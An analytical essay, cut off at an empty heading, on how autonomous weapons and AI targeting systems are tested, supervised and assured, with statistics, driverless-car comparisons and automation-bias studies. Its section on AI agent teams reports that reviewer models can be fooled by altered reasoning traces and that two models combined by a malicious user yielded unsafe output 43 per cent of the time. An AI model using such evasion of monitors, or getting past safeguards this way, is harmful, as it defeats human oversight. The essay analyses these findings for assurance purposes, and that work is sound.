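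A bigger problem is that an enemy can deliberately create the conditions in which a system fails. A trial measures the average error under whatever conditions the testers chose. Browne and Bailey give the example of target-recognition software that excels in clear weather but fails in fog or against camouflage made to fool it. Fog comes by chance, but an enemy who finds camouflage that works will use it wherever possible. Suppose a drone makes 1 wrong selection in 2,000 on average, but 4 in 10 when someone has left a cheap heat lamp beside a civilian lorry. The average was accurate when the testers measured it, but it will no longer predict the drone's error rate once the enemy starts using lamps.

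Testers can appoint a "red team" to play the enemy and look for tricks that fool the system. Any trick it finds shows the engineers a definite weakness. They learn much less if it finds nothing in a month, because a real enemy has longer to look and may recover drones from the battlefield to study.

Test sites also differ from the places where the weapon will be used. Browne and Bailey note that a vision system trained mostly on desert images may perform poorly in jungle. Even on identical terrain, the wrong-target rate rises when real targets are scarce, so a test range with many tanks and few tractors will make a weapon look better than it is.

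Some scenes are so rare that they may not appear in trials. If a school bus breaks down beside a military convoy once in every 5,000 attacks, there is about a 55 per cent chance that 3,000 randomly chosen trials won't include it. Testers can stage the scene if they think of it. They would then learn how the drone behaves in it, but to calculate an overall error rate they would still have to guess how often it occurs in war.

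A computer can simulate a million attacks overnight, but those runs only measure how the software performs in the simulated world. Suppose testers repeat 300 of the simulated attacks with a real drone and find that the simulator predicted every outcome correctly. By the 3/n rule, the simulator could still be wrong about 1 attack in 100. A million simulated attacks without an error therefore cannot show that the drone errs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 real ones, unless there is some other reason to trust the simulator. Simulation is more useful for finding errors than for proving that they are rare, because testers can check a suspicious scene with a real drone afterwards.

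Each software update creates a partly new system. Zhao and colleagues point out that when a driverless car's failure requires a redesign, the earlier data may become obsolete. If engineers update a drone every two weeks, they would have to run more than 200 trials a day to complete 3,000 on each version. In practice, they repeat a selection of old tests, which can reveal that the drone has lost an ability but may well miss a new kind of mistake. Commanders can revise their estimates from experience in service, but only after the decision to field the weapon.

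### The missing argument

A count of failure-free trials needs an explanation of why those trials are a good guide to performance in the field. An assurance case provides this explanation by combining a claim that the system is acceptable for a given use, evidence for the claim, and an argument connecting the two.

For the drone that hunts military radars at sea, the claim could be that it selects the wrong transmitter in fewer than 5 per cent of attacks, inside a checked area, for thirty minutes. The evidence could be 59 trials without a wrong selection. The argument would have to be that the tested drone ran the same software as the ones going to sea, that the transmitters on the range imitated the enemy's signals and likely decoys, and that the testers counted every wrong selection, even when the drone then missed. If intelligence officers discover a new decoy, the 59 results remain valid,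 but the argument no longer holds because the trials did not include that decoy.

Richard and colleagues write that an assurance file needs a claim, evidence and a sound argument connecting the two. A claim has no basis without evidence, and test data don't help anyone make a decision unless they are tied to a claim. A file that has both but lacks a sound argument gives only the appearance of assurance. This fault is probably the hardest to spot because the file looks complete. Richard and colleagues also separate three jobs. Testers produce data, evaluators judge it against stated criteria, and an official, usually from outside the test organisation, weighs that judgment against need, cost and schedule before deciding whether to field the system.

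### When the system is a team of AI agents

Richard and colleagues (August 2026) then examined whether such an argument can hold for AI agents that advise a headquarters, like those in the Pentagon's Agent Network. They screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, listed 240 testing practices, and interviewed a dozen experts. They asked what each practice takes for granted and identified eight assumptions, grouped in four clusters, all of which AI agents weaken.

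| Cluster | What testers assume | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents devise new actions as they work |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The connected databases, tools and platforms stay the same | Agents can gain tools and helper agents after approval |
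| Stability | Repeated trials measure one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small variations grow |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Agents remember, and memory alters their behaviour |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Parts that work alone are a guide to the whole | Agents exchange free text, and sound outputs can conflict |
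| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can step in | Agents are opaque, changeable and fast |

One of the imagined systems shows how a system's memory can mislead the officers who rely on it. It maintains a naval task group's picture of the ships and aircraft around it, using radar, airborne surveillance, submarine sensors and allied reports. When one group of officers relieves another, the system passes on both observations and its own earlier inferences without marking which is which. Suppose that on Monday it inferred from a fishing boat's odd course that the boat was laying mines. On Wednesday a new officer sees a minelayer on the screen and cannot tell that no sensor ever detected a mine.

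If every trial began with an empty memory, 3,000 clean trials would not have covered a system that carries memory over from earlier watches. The usual rules don't require a new test, because nobody has altered the software. Freezing the memory would keep the system as it was when tested, but the navy would then lose the continuity between watches that it wanted.

In this example, the inference from the system that testers examined to the one on the ship three days later is weak, even if the trials contain no mistakes and the claim is clear. Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods can't support a broad claim about how a whole system of this kind will behave. They propose ten narrower claims that better methods might support.

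Three of these concern what the system may do. Testers would have to show that the system has a limited role and setting, that they can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, and that software checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules before they go ahead. Recognising unsafe plans is hard at scale. Another AI model can review the agent's recorded steps, but researchers have found that changing an agent's written reasoning, without changing its actions, can raise the reviewer's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues consider such reviewers better suited to sorting cases for attention than to certifying a system.

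Three more claims concern change over time: that testers can tell a real shift in behaviour from ordinary variation, that they can find its cause and judge whether it was warranted, and that an authorised correction reaches everything that depended on the false information before the mission ends. In the naval example, someone would have to remove the imaginary minelayer from the picture and from any plan that accounted for it.

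The last four apply to teams of agents. Testers would need to re-establish their confidence in each member for the team as a whole, observe the messages agents send each other, trace failures to their origin, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group. An experiment in which a malicious user combined two AI models shows why the first is needed. Each model complied with harmful requests less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone, but together they produced unsafe output 43 per cent of the time.

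None of the ten claims covers the human supervisor in full. Evidence about supervision requires experiments with people, which the review left out.

The study has other limits. It relies on public documents, so classified programmes may already do better. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from how agents and tests work and ran no trials of their own. They also excluded simpler software, such as ordinary image recognition, so their findings apply more directly to Agent Network than to an attack drone. A drone with fixed software and no memory of earlier flights avoids most of the stability problems in the table, and its testers have to worry mainly about the enemy and the surroundings.

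### Where tight limits may be enough

Trials may be sufficient for some weapons if the conditions of use are narrow. Engineers already reason this way about automated driving. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard that calls for defining where a system may operate, detecting when it has left those conditions, and switching to a safe fallback. Modest reliability goals also require far fewer trials. For robots that inspect offshore rigs, Zhao and colleagues calculate that fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles could support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 per mile, if there is already strong evidence of safety.

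Missile defence is the best military example. A ship's gun such as Phalanx operates in a small volume of air around the ship, and very little except a missile flies fast and straight at a warship. Testers can fire real targets at it and vary their height, speed and number. The enemy can adapt here too, but physics limits the options, since a missile slow enough to pass for an airliner would be easier to shoot down. The crew may die if the gun fails to fire at a missile, which justifies accepting some risk that it will fire at the wrong target.

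Trials have to measure whether a system would attack the wrong thing. Shooting down 59 target missiles out of 59 doesn't show whether the gun would fire at a friendly helicopter. To find out, testers have to send harmless aircraft past it on the paths that look most like an attack, or play it recordings of such flights. Critics doubt that some missile defences will hit their targets. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes Gabe Murphy of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, who expects the space-based interceptors of America's planned Golden Dome to perform badly in realistic tests. That would be a good reason not to buy them, but it wouldn't show whether they would attack the wrong thing.

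The case for narrow limits is convincing for a gun on a warship in open water. But it depends on the armed force keeping to those limits, which the Army did not do with Patriot's automatic mode. The crew also has to be able to recognise that conditions have changed and be willing to switch the automatic mode off.

### Who does the testing in the United States

The American military services generally test their own weapons, so the organisation that wants a weapon also produces much of the evidence for it. An independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees this work for the programmes on its list and answers directly to the defence secretary and Congress. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) notes that Congress created the test office in 1983 after scandals over rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an air-defence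 gun that failed its tests. Independent results are especially important for autonomous weapons, because the senior officials who must approve them before fielding can't run trials themselves.

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support within seven days. The official reasons, given in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), were that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

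Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions, 20 of them vacant, citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The cut in civilian posts was therefore between 63 and 76 per cent, depending on which figure is right. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number of civilians had risen back to 45 by September 2025.

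GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) records that the office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. Even so, there are now nearly four programmes for each civilian post, up from about two. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

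Some of the losses are directly relevant to AI weapons. According to Defense News, the office has gaps in its knowledge of electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that pushes forces towards autonomy. It also closed two directorates, one covering emerging technologies and the other missile defence, though it set up new units for cyber and space. Only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes using a fast acquisition route were on its list in February 2026. Staff fear that the services could use that route to avoid realistic tests, and new drones seem likely candidates for it.

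GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. It also identified a greater risk of undetected faults, though it did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with one. Hegseth has defended faster buying in general by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This trade is reasonable when troops urgently need a radio and the worst outcome is that it doesn't work. But an autonomous weapon with an undetected fault may attack the wrong target, so skipping tests to get it sooner can also increase operational risk, including for civilians and allies who had no say in the decision.

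By the end of July 2026, the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. According to Military Times, an official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from them. That is a real danger, because an enemy who knows the conditions in which a weapon fails can try to create them. But federal law requires the office to produce an unclassified version of its reports, and without public access to the reports, outsiders can't check whether a weapon's trials resembled the war it is meant for.

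## What a record of supervised use proves

After trials end, each engagement in service adds to a system's record, under conditions that no test range can fully imitate. The intuitive approach is for a force to start with a few closely supervised engagements and allow more, with less supervision, as long as the record stays clean. It is harder to know how much a clean record proves when the people who keep it also stop the system's mistakes, and when nobody learns what many of the strikes hit.

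### How confidence grows with use

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a cycle in which a little confidence in a system justifies using it a little, and if nothing goes wrong, there is reason to be more confident. The paper works out the mathematics for driverless vehicles, but the same mathematics applies to any long series of similar tasks.

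Suppose officers think there is a 90 per cent chance that a new targeting system never selects a wrong target, and a 10 per cent chance that a hidden flaw makes it do so in 1 per cent of engagements. The system then completes 300 engagements without a mistake. A flawed system would manage this with a probability of 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent, whereas a flawless one always would. By Bayes' rule, the officers' belief in the flaw should now be

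(0.10 × 0.049) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.049) ≈ 0.005.

It has fallen from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

All the danger in this example comes from uncertainty about whether the system has the flaw. Strigini (2025) makes a similar point about airliners. If 90 per cent of newly certified models had an accident once in ten million flights, and the other 10 per cent once in a hundred flights, a passenger flying on a new model would face about a 1 in 1,000 risk of an accident. The officers also start with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong target in the next engagement, which falls to about 1 in 18,000 after the clean record.

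This calculation assumes that supervisors notice every mistake. If they miss half of all errors, a flawed system produces a visible error in only 0.5 per cent of engagements and has a 22 per cent chance of a clean record over 300 engagements. A clean record then lowers the officers' estimate of the probability that the system is flawed only to about 2.4 per cent. If supervisors notice just one error in ten, the estimate falls only to 7.6 per cent, so the officers have learned very little from the record.

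The officers also assumed that they knew how bad the flaw would be. Bishop and colleagues avoid this with "conservative Bayesian inference". The assessor states only the chance that the system never errs, and the calculation assumes that, if the system does err, it does so at the rate that gives the least confidence in future engagements. For 300 clean engagements with 1,500 to come, that rate is about 1 in 800. A system with that rate has a 69 per cent chance of getting through the first 300 without a mistake, but only a 16 per cent chance of getting through the next 1,500. Even on this pessimistic assumption, the officers can be 94 per cent confident that the next 1,500 engagements will include no wrong target.

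With a 90 per cent initial belief, a clean record supports about five times as much further use as it covers. Officers who started at 50 per cent and wanted 95 per cent confidence could allow only 60 more engagements after the first 300. They would have to start at about 95 per cent to have that confidence over a hundred times as much use as they had seen. A clean record can therefore extend the confidence that comes from good engineering and trials, but can't replace it.

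A force also uses up this allowance faster as it fields more weapons. 1,500 engagements would last about four years at one a day, but two weeks at 110 a day, roughly the rate at which Ukraine reportedly used Hornet drones in 2026. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if a fleet grows at a steady rate, each clean year supports about another year and a half, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size.

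The method suits simple machines better than complicated ones, because it requires a substantial chance that the system never errs. Bishop and colleagues find this plausible for some simple safety devices, but generally not for vehicle controls that depend on machine learning. A device that disarms a drone outside a set area might qualify, but software that selects lorries as targets on a busy road would not, since everyone expects it to make some mistakes. A single mishap also destroys all the confidence that this version of the method has built up. Losing all confidence is reasonable if a gun fires at an airliner. If officers expect a drone to choose the wrong target in 2 per cent of attacks, it makes more sense to count the mistakes and estimate the rate directly. Bootstrapping can then be kept for rare disasters, such as an attack on a full bus.

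Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a more basic objection in his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022). He argued that letting a clean test record alone justify further testing exposes the public to undue risk. He suggested instead that operation should expand as the safety case (the whole argument that the system is safe, not just its mileage) improves. The objection applies to weapons too, because the people near the first 300 targets bear the risk of the experiment. Human supervision makes that risk easier to defend, since an officer can stop some mistakes, but it also makes the record harder to interpret.

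### How supervision distorts the record

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 40 are wrong. The officer refuses 30 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 20 of the right ones. The force then attacks 950 targets, and 10 of them are wrong, which is about 1 per cent. That rate is accurate for the officer and the system together. If a commander uses it to justify removing the officer, the rate will rise to 4 per cent.

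One remedy is to count the refusals as well, but then somebody has to find out which were correct. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same problem for a safety monitor that can make a driverless car brake. If the car brakes and no crash follows, that doesn't show that it needed to brake. Engineers have to use the recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked, and the answer depends partly on how they model other drivers. For a refused strike, the question is simply whether the lorry was carrying ammunition. But a drone or a person has to keep following the lorry to find out, and both are usually needed elsewhere.

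Officers who miss errors also make a system's record look better than it is. An officer who approves everything, perhaps through automation bias, produces no vetoes, so a system can look readier to act alone under careless supervision than under careful supervision.

Commanders also tend to begin with easy cases, which is prudent but leaves little evidence about harder ones. If 280 of the 300 clean engagements took place in open desert and 20 in towns, the record rules out only error rates above about 14 per cent in towns. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, warn about the same problem in road tests made up of "easy" miles.

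*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) found that more clean use can eventually reduce confidence in a system. This can happen because successes may come in runs when conditions stay the same. Salako and Muhammad calculated the confidence of an extremely cautious assessor who isn't sure that each result is independent of the one before. It rises at first, then falls, and in the end approaches zero. The result depends on worst-case assumptions, and it doesn't mean that a weapon gets worse by succeeding. But after many clean strikes on the same road, another thousand may show mainly that conditions on that road are easy.

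Records can also be too crude. Salako and Muhammad's main example is a log that counts failures without recording whether each was a false alarm or a missed danger. They asked how much failure-free operation an assessor would need after one failure to regain 95 per cent confidence. A calculation that ignored the type of failure could make the requirement look modest, while one that included it could require about a thousand times as much, or show that no amount would be enough. Their numbers don't carry over to targeting software, because they assume a goal of roughly one failure in ten billion decisions, which is far beyond any such software. But their practical advice still applies, so a force should record separately whether the system attacked a wrong target or overlooked a right one, and in what conditions.

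### Finding out what the strikes hit

Silent running avoids much of the distortion from vetoes, because nobody has to stop the software's mistakes and they all remain in the log for someone to find. A force can continue this after the system enters service by having people judge some cases without seeing the software's answer, or by running a new version silently beside the old one. But silent running cannot show how the enemy will react, because the enemy has no reason to develop decoys against a system that never fires.

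Blind re-checking can be used to estimate how many errors supervisors miss. Reviewers re-examine a random sample of cases, including refused targets and objects that the software ignored, without knowing what the machine or the officer decided. Comparing their findings with the supervisors' gives an estimate of the errors that neither group found. Suppose the supervisors caught 20 errors in the sample and the reviewers caught 30, of which 15 were the same. The reviewers found three quarters of the supervisors' errors. If they found three quarters of all errors, there were 40 in total, and the supervisors caught half. This works only if the two groups miss errors independently. If a decoy is good enough to fool both groups, the estimated total will be too low.

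Reviewers who look at the same blurred image as the supervisor may never learn what the object was, so someone also has to investigate strikes afterward. Investigators can visit the site, talk to survivors, and compare hospital records with the strike log. They should investigate a random selection of strikes as well as those that draw complaints, because complaints come mostly from places with survivors, telephones and journalists.

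War makes it difficult to check whether a strike hit a legitimate target. The explosion may destroy a vehicle and its load, and the site may remain behind enemy lines for years. A dead man without a uniform may have been a fighter or a farmer. Both sides also have reasons to lie about what was hit and who was killed.

Many strikes will therefore have to be recorded as "unknown" rather than right or wrong. Suppose the officers in the first example can confirm that 200 of the 300 targets were correct but learn nothing about the other 100. Only the 200 should count, and the estimated probability of the flaw falls to about 1.5 per cent instead of 0.5. Even 1.5 per cent may be too low, because mistaken strikes are probably harder to confirm than successful ones. A destroyed missile launcher burns for hours and appears in satellite images, but a mistaken strike on a farmer's van may leave little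 to see.

### When the surroundings change

Suppose all 300 clean engagements took place in the desert and the next campaign is in a city. If the hidden flaw causes errors only among buildings, a flawed system would have had the same clean record as a flawless one. The officers should then still put the chance of the flaw at 10 per cent.

The old record usually still counts as evidence, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to calculate how much. Its example is a driverless car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that the new season is no more dangerous than the old, partly because difficult situations fall from 14 to 9 per cent of the total. With that confidence, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure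 count as much as about 120 summer ones. Once the car has also completed 200 summer scenarios without a failure, including the winter record raises the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 from 84 to 90 per cent, and further winter driving adds very little.

This is a single invented example in which the car doesn't change. It is also a favourable one, because the car moves from harder conditions to easier ones. Weapons often move the other way, from open country into towns, or from an enemy taken by surprise to one who has had months to prepare. Nobody could then justify 90 per cent confidence that the new conditions are no worse, and the old record should count for much less than it does in the car example.

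### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of machines taking over a dangerous task in stages. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock published the estimate, which follows from the 3/n rule, that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show they were as safe as human drivers. At the time, this seemed to show that road testing could never settle the question.

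The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, Waymo still has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately. But injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference in injuries could be detected long before a difference in deaths. A military force that wants to learn quickly should likewise count small failures, such as a drone locking onto a civilian lorry and then breaking off.

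These are Waymo's own figures, but independent researchers have found the same pattern in a smaller sample. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. It found that over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police. They had 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the cars did not use freeways during the study, and freeways account for 22 per cent of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. The cars also often drove empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury.

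This comparison was hard to make because companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and at first had to report even minor scrapes that no human driver would mention. The researchers read the reports of 736 crashes and judged only 22 per cent serious enough to count. The study, *Rise of the machines*, concludes that this method is unsustainable as fleets grow. A military record would likewise need to count engagements as well as errors, and to use one definition of an error for both people and machines.

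Waymo has expanded in steps, opening to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. In July 2026, it announced that it would soon remove the human specialists from its cars in four more cities, where the cars would at first carry only Waymo employees. At the same time, it was starting to run its software on a new model of car with a specialist on board. Waymo thus restored supervision because the vehicle had changed, although nothing had gone wrong.

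Cruise, a rival owned mostly by General Motors, lost permission to operate after one accident. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. That month, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, calling the cars unsafe for public use and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide.

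The department did not wait for a statistical trend, which would have been hard to establish. IIHS counted 50 reportable Cruise crashes but could not calculate a rate because it had no mileage data for the company. The accident also followed a sequence of events that few testers would have thought to stage. One such case can justify a suspension, even if the overall crash rate is low, because it reveals a type of failure that may happen again.

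Koopman and Wagner accept that companies will have to put self-driving cars on the road before they can be statistically confident that the cars are safe. If a company collects data over 100 million miles of driving, about 37 per cent of the dangers that each occur roughly once in that distance will not appear in the data. Koopman and Wagner would still allow deployment if the company tests as much as is practicable, follows sound engineering standards, learns from operation after launch, and has a strong safety culture. Learning from operation includes investigating near misses, because a company that waits for several fatal crashes before it acts has waited too long. They also reject the promise of later updates as an excuse for launching a poor product.

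An armed force could meet the conditions on testing and engineering before it fields a weapon. It can learn from using the weapon only if it knows what its strikes hit, and people will report near misses only if reporting them doesn't ruin their careers. Koopman and Wagner's bargain allows earlier use in exchange for better feedback, so a force that can't get that feedback has no good case for earlier use.

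### Where the comparison with cars fails

When a driverless car hits someone, the victim, the police, the insurers and the car's own cameras all produce evidence. A drone that hits the wrong lorry 100 kilometres behind enemy lines may leave no evidence that its owners see. Researchers can also compare driverless cars with human drivers, who covered about 222 billion miles in the areas and years of the IIHS study. There is no similar record of how often soldiers choose the wrong target.

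Richard and colleagues note that engineers can describe a car's operating conditions fairly well in advance by weather, type of road and speed, but that military operations are hard to describe this way because they take place against an enemy. The enemy will try to make the system fail, and a clean record may only mean that they haven't found its weakness yet. Each attack also gives the enemy more to study, so the record can become a less reliable guide to the future even as it grows.

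The car companies are also accountable to outsiders. A state regulator could stop Cruise, and independent researchers could check Waymo. Armed forces mostly evaluate themselves and can classify the results.

Holding back is less risky for many autonomous weapons than for self-driving cars. A drone that cannot reliably identify a target can usually hold its fire and fly on, whereas a car that cannot determine what to do still has to deal with the traffic around it. A ship's missile defences are an exception, because holding fire may let a missile sink the ship.

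### When to restore supervision

If a clean record can justify reducing supervision, bad news should be able to restore it. A force has to decide beforehand what counts as bad news, because in the middle of a campaign there will always be a reason to carry on. These signals seem the most useful:

| Signal | What may have happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed attack on a wrong target | The system has a flaw that nobody knew about | Require approval for all weapons with that software until investigators find the cause |
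| More justified vetoes or near misses | The error rate is rising, but supervisors still catch the errors | Postpone any reduction in supervision and re-check more cases |
| A sudden change in how many targets the system selects | The enemy is using decoys, or real targets have become scarce | Return to approval in that area |
| The enemy captures a working drone | The enemy can look for ways to fool it | Return to approval until a red team has looked for the same tricks |
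| A change in software, sensors or memory | The record describes a different system | Go back to silent running |
| Fewer strikes with a known result | Errors could rise without anybody noticing | Reduce the number of strikes to what investigators can check |

Waiting for the error rate to rise before restoring supervision is slow and allows more strikes on wrong targets. Suppose officials accept a wrong-target rate of 2 per cent and will restore supervision if investigators find six or more wrong targets among 100 checked strikes. If the rate is still 2 per cent, this rule causes a false alarm less than 2 per cent of the time. If the rate has risen to 10 per cent, the rule detects the rise 94 per cent of the time, but by then the drones have hit about ten wrong targets, or about fifty if investigators can check only one strike in five. Signs that appear before the damage, such as a new decoy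 or a run of justified vetoes, are therefore worth acting on even though they are less certain.

Richard and colleagues describe a way to detect changes in an AI agent's behaviour before they cause visible failures. Testers run the agent many times on the same task, with the same software, tools and memory, to measure how much its behaviour normally varies. Monitors then compare its actions in service with that baseline. One weakness is that a good average can hide severe instability in particular cases.

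A force can restore supervision only if it has kept the means to supervise, which the US Army failed to do with Patriot. It needs trained officers, enough time for them to examine targets, and a working link to the weapon. Commanders can't restore a human veto over a drone that has no antenna, so they have to ground it or send it only against a target that a person has already chosen.

Fixing a fault in the weapon doesn't automatically make its old record valid evidence again. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may make its failure rate go up and down without lasting improvement. Engineers who retrain a drone to recognise buses may make it worse at recognising ambulances. If they can show that the new version is no worse than the old, the earlier engagements still provide some evidence. Otherwise, the weapon should return to supervised use and build a new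 record.

A force can also set conditions in advance for evidence to expire even if there has been no accident. An approval might lapse after six months, or sooner if the weapon moves to another region, the enemy introduces a new decoy, or engineers change the software. Supervision should then return by default, and anyone who wants to reduce it again should have to present new evidence. Without this default, an old approval stays in effect because nobody has found time to review it.

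Richard and colleagues also recommend making a named officer responsible for the remaining uncertainty and having that officer sign a statement of what the record doesn't cover. For the desert system, the officer might state that nobody has checked its results in towns or at night, and that the outcomes of 100 of its 300 engagements are unknown. The officer needs the authority to restore supervision merely on suspicion that the weapon has failed, and shouldn't be someone whose promotion depends on the number of targets hit.

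## How well human supervisors catch the machine's errors

An officer who reviews an AI system's targets can stop only the mistakes they notice. In a simple model, the share of proposals that are wrong and still get through is the machine's wrong-target rate multiplied by the share of its errors that the reviewer misses. If 5 per cent of proposals are wrong and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of those, 2 per cent get through. If the reviewer catches only 20 per cent, 4 per cent get through, which is little better than the 5 per cent that would get through with no reviewer.

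Reviewers also reject correct targets by mistake, which prevents attacks the force wanted to make and may leave an enemy missile launcher free to fire. The table shows what happens to 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets attacked | Right targets attacked | Wrong-target rate of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| Catches 20% of errors, rejects no right targets | 40 | 950 | 4.0% |
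| Catches 60% of errors, rejects no right targets | 20 | 950 | 2.1% |
| Catches 60% of errors, rejects 10% of right targets | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Rejects 60% of everything at random | 20 | 380 | 5.0% |

The reviewer who refuses at random stops 30 attacks on wrong targets, as many as the careful reviewers do, but the attacks that go ahead are as likely to be wrong as they were before review. Frequent refusals therefore don't prove that supervision is good.

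The model leaves out some difficulties. Machines tend to make mistakes on images that are hard for people too, so a reviewer who can identify 90 per cent of all vehicles may do much worse on those the software got wrong. The reviewer also sees only what the machine proposes. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues in *The Triage Trap* that this is a different problem from trusting the machine too much, because nobody can reconsider a target, or an innocent explanation for one, that never appeared on the screen.

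### Identifying aircraft with unreliable advice

Researchers look for two opposite tendencies in reviewers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information shows it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its output even when it is right.

In the largest experiment on a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. They gave a first answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn told them the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described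 this adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed theirs about 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate amount 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it, and so trust it too much. That is plausible, but half of the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. People also seemed to take their own ability into account. Those who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

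In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took part in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group, after statistical adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

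Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This is hard to accept as it stands, because only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so participants would have had to reject roughly nine tenths of it. The 516 rounds counted for the cadets roughly match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and the cadet had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their first answer because they were confident in it, without distrusting the machine.

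The results allow a rough estimate of how many errors each group would catch. A participant could miss the AI's mistake by making the same mistake before seeing its answer, or by switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing. If they did about as well in the easier test rounds, the cadets missed around 31 per cent of the AI's errors and the public around 66 per cent. With a machine that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the cadets would let through errors in about 1.6 per cent of all identifications and the public in about 3.3 per cent. By this estimate, the cadets' advantage came mostly from being better at recognising aircraft, and less from how they treated the advice.

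Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), but whether it was described as an AI or a person made almost no difference. The public hardly reacted to either description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated, but the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong just as often as the other one. The cadets trusted the description of the testing, which is justified only if the testing covered the conditions they face.

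It is also unclear whether West Point's training explains the difference. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Cadets had more background in AI, but there was no significant link in the statistical model between that background and following wrong advice. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, Horowitz said the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

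### Deciding whether to strike

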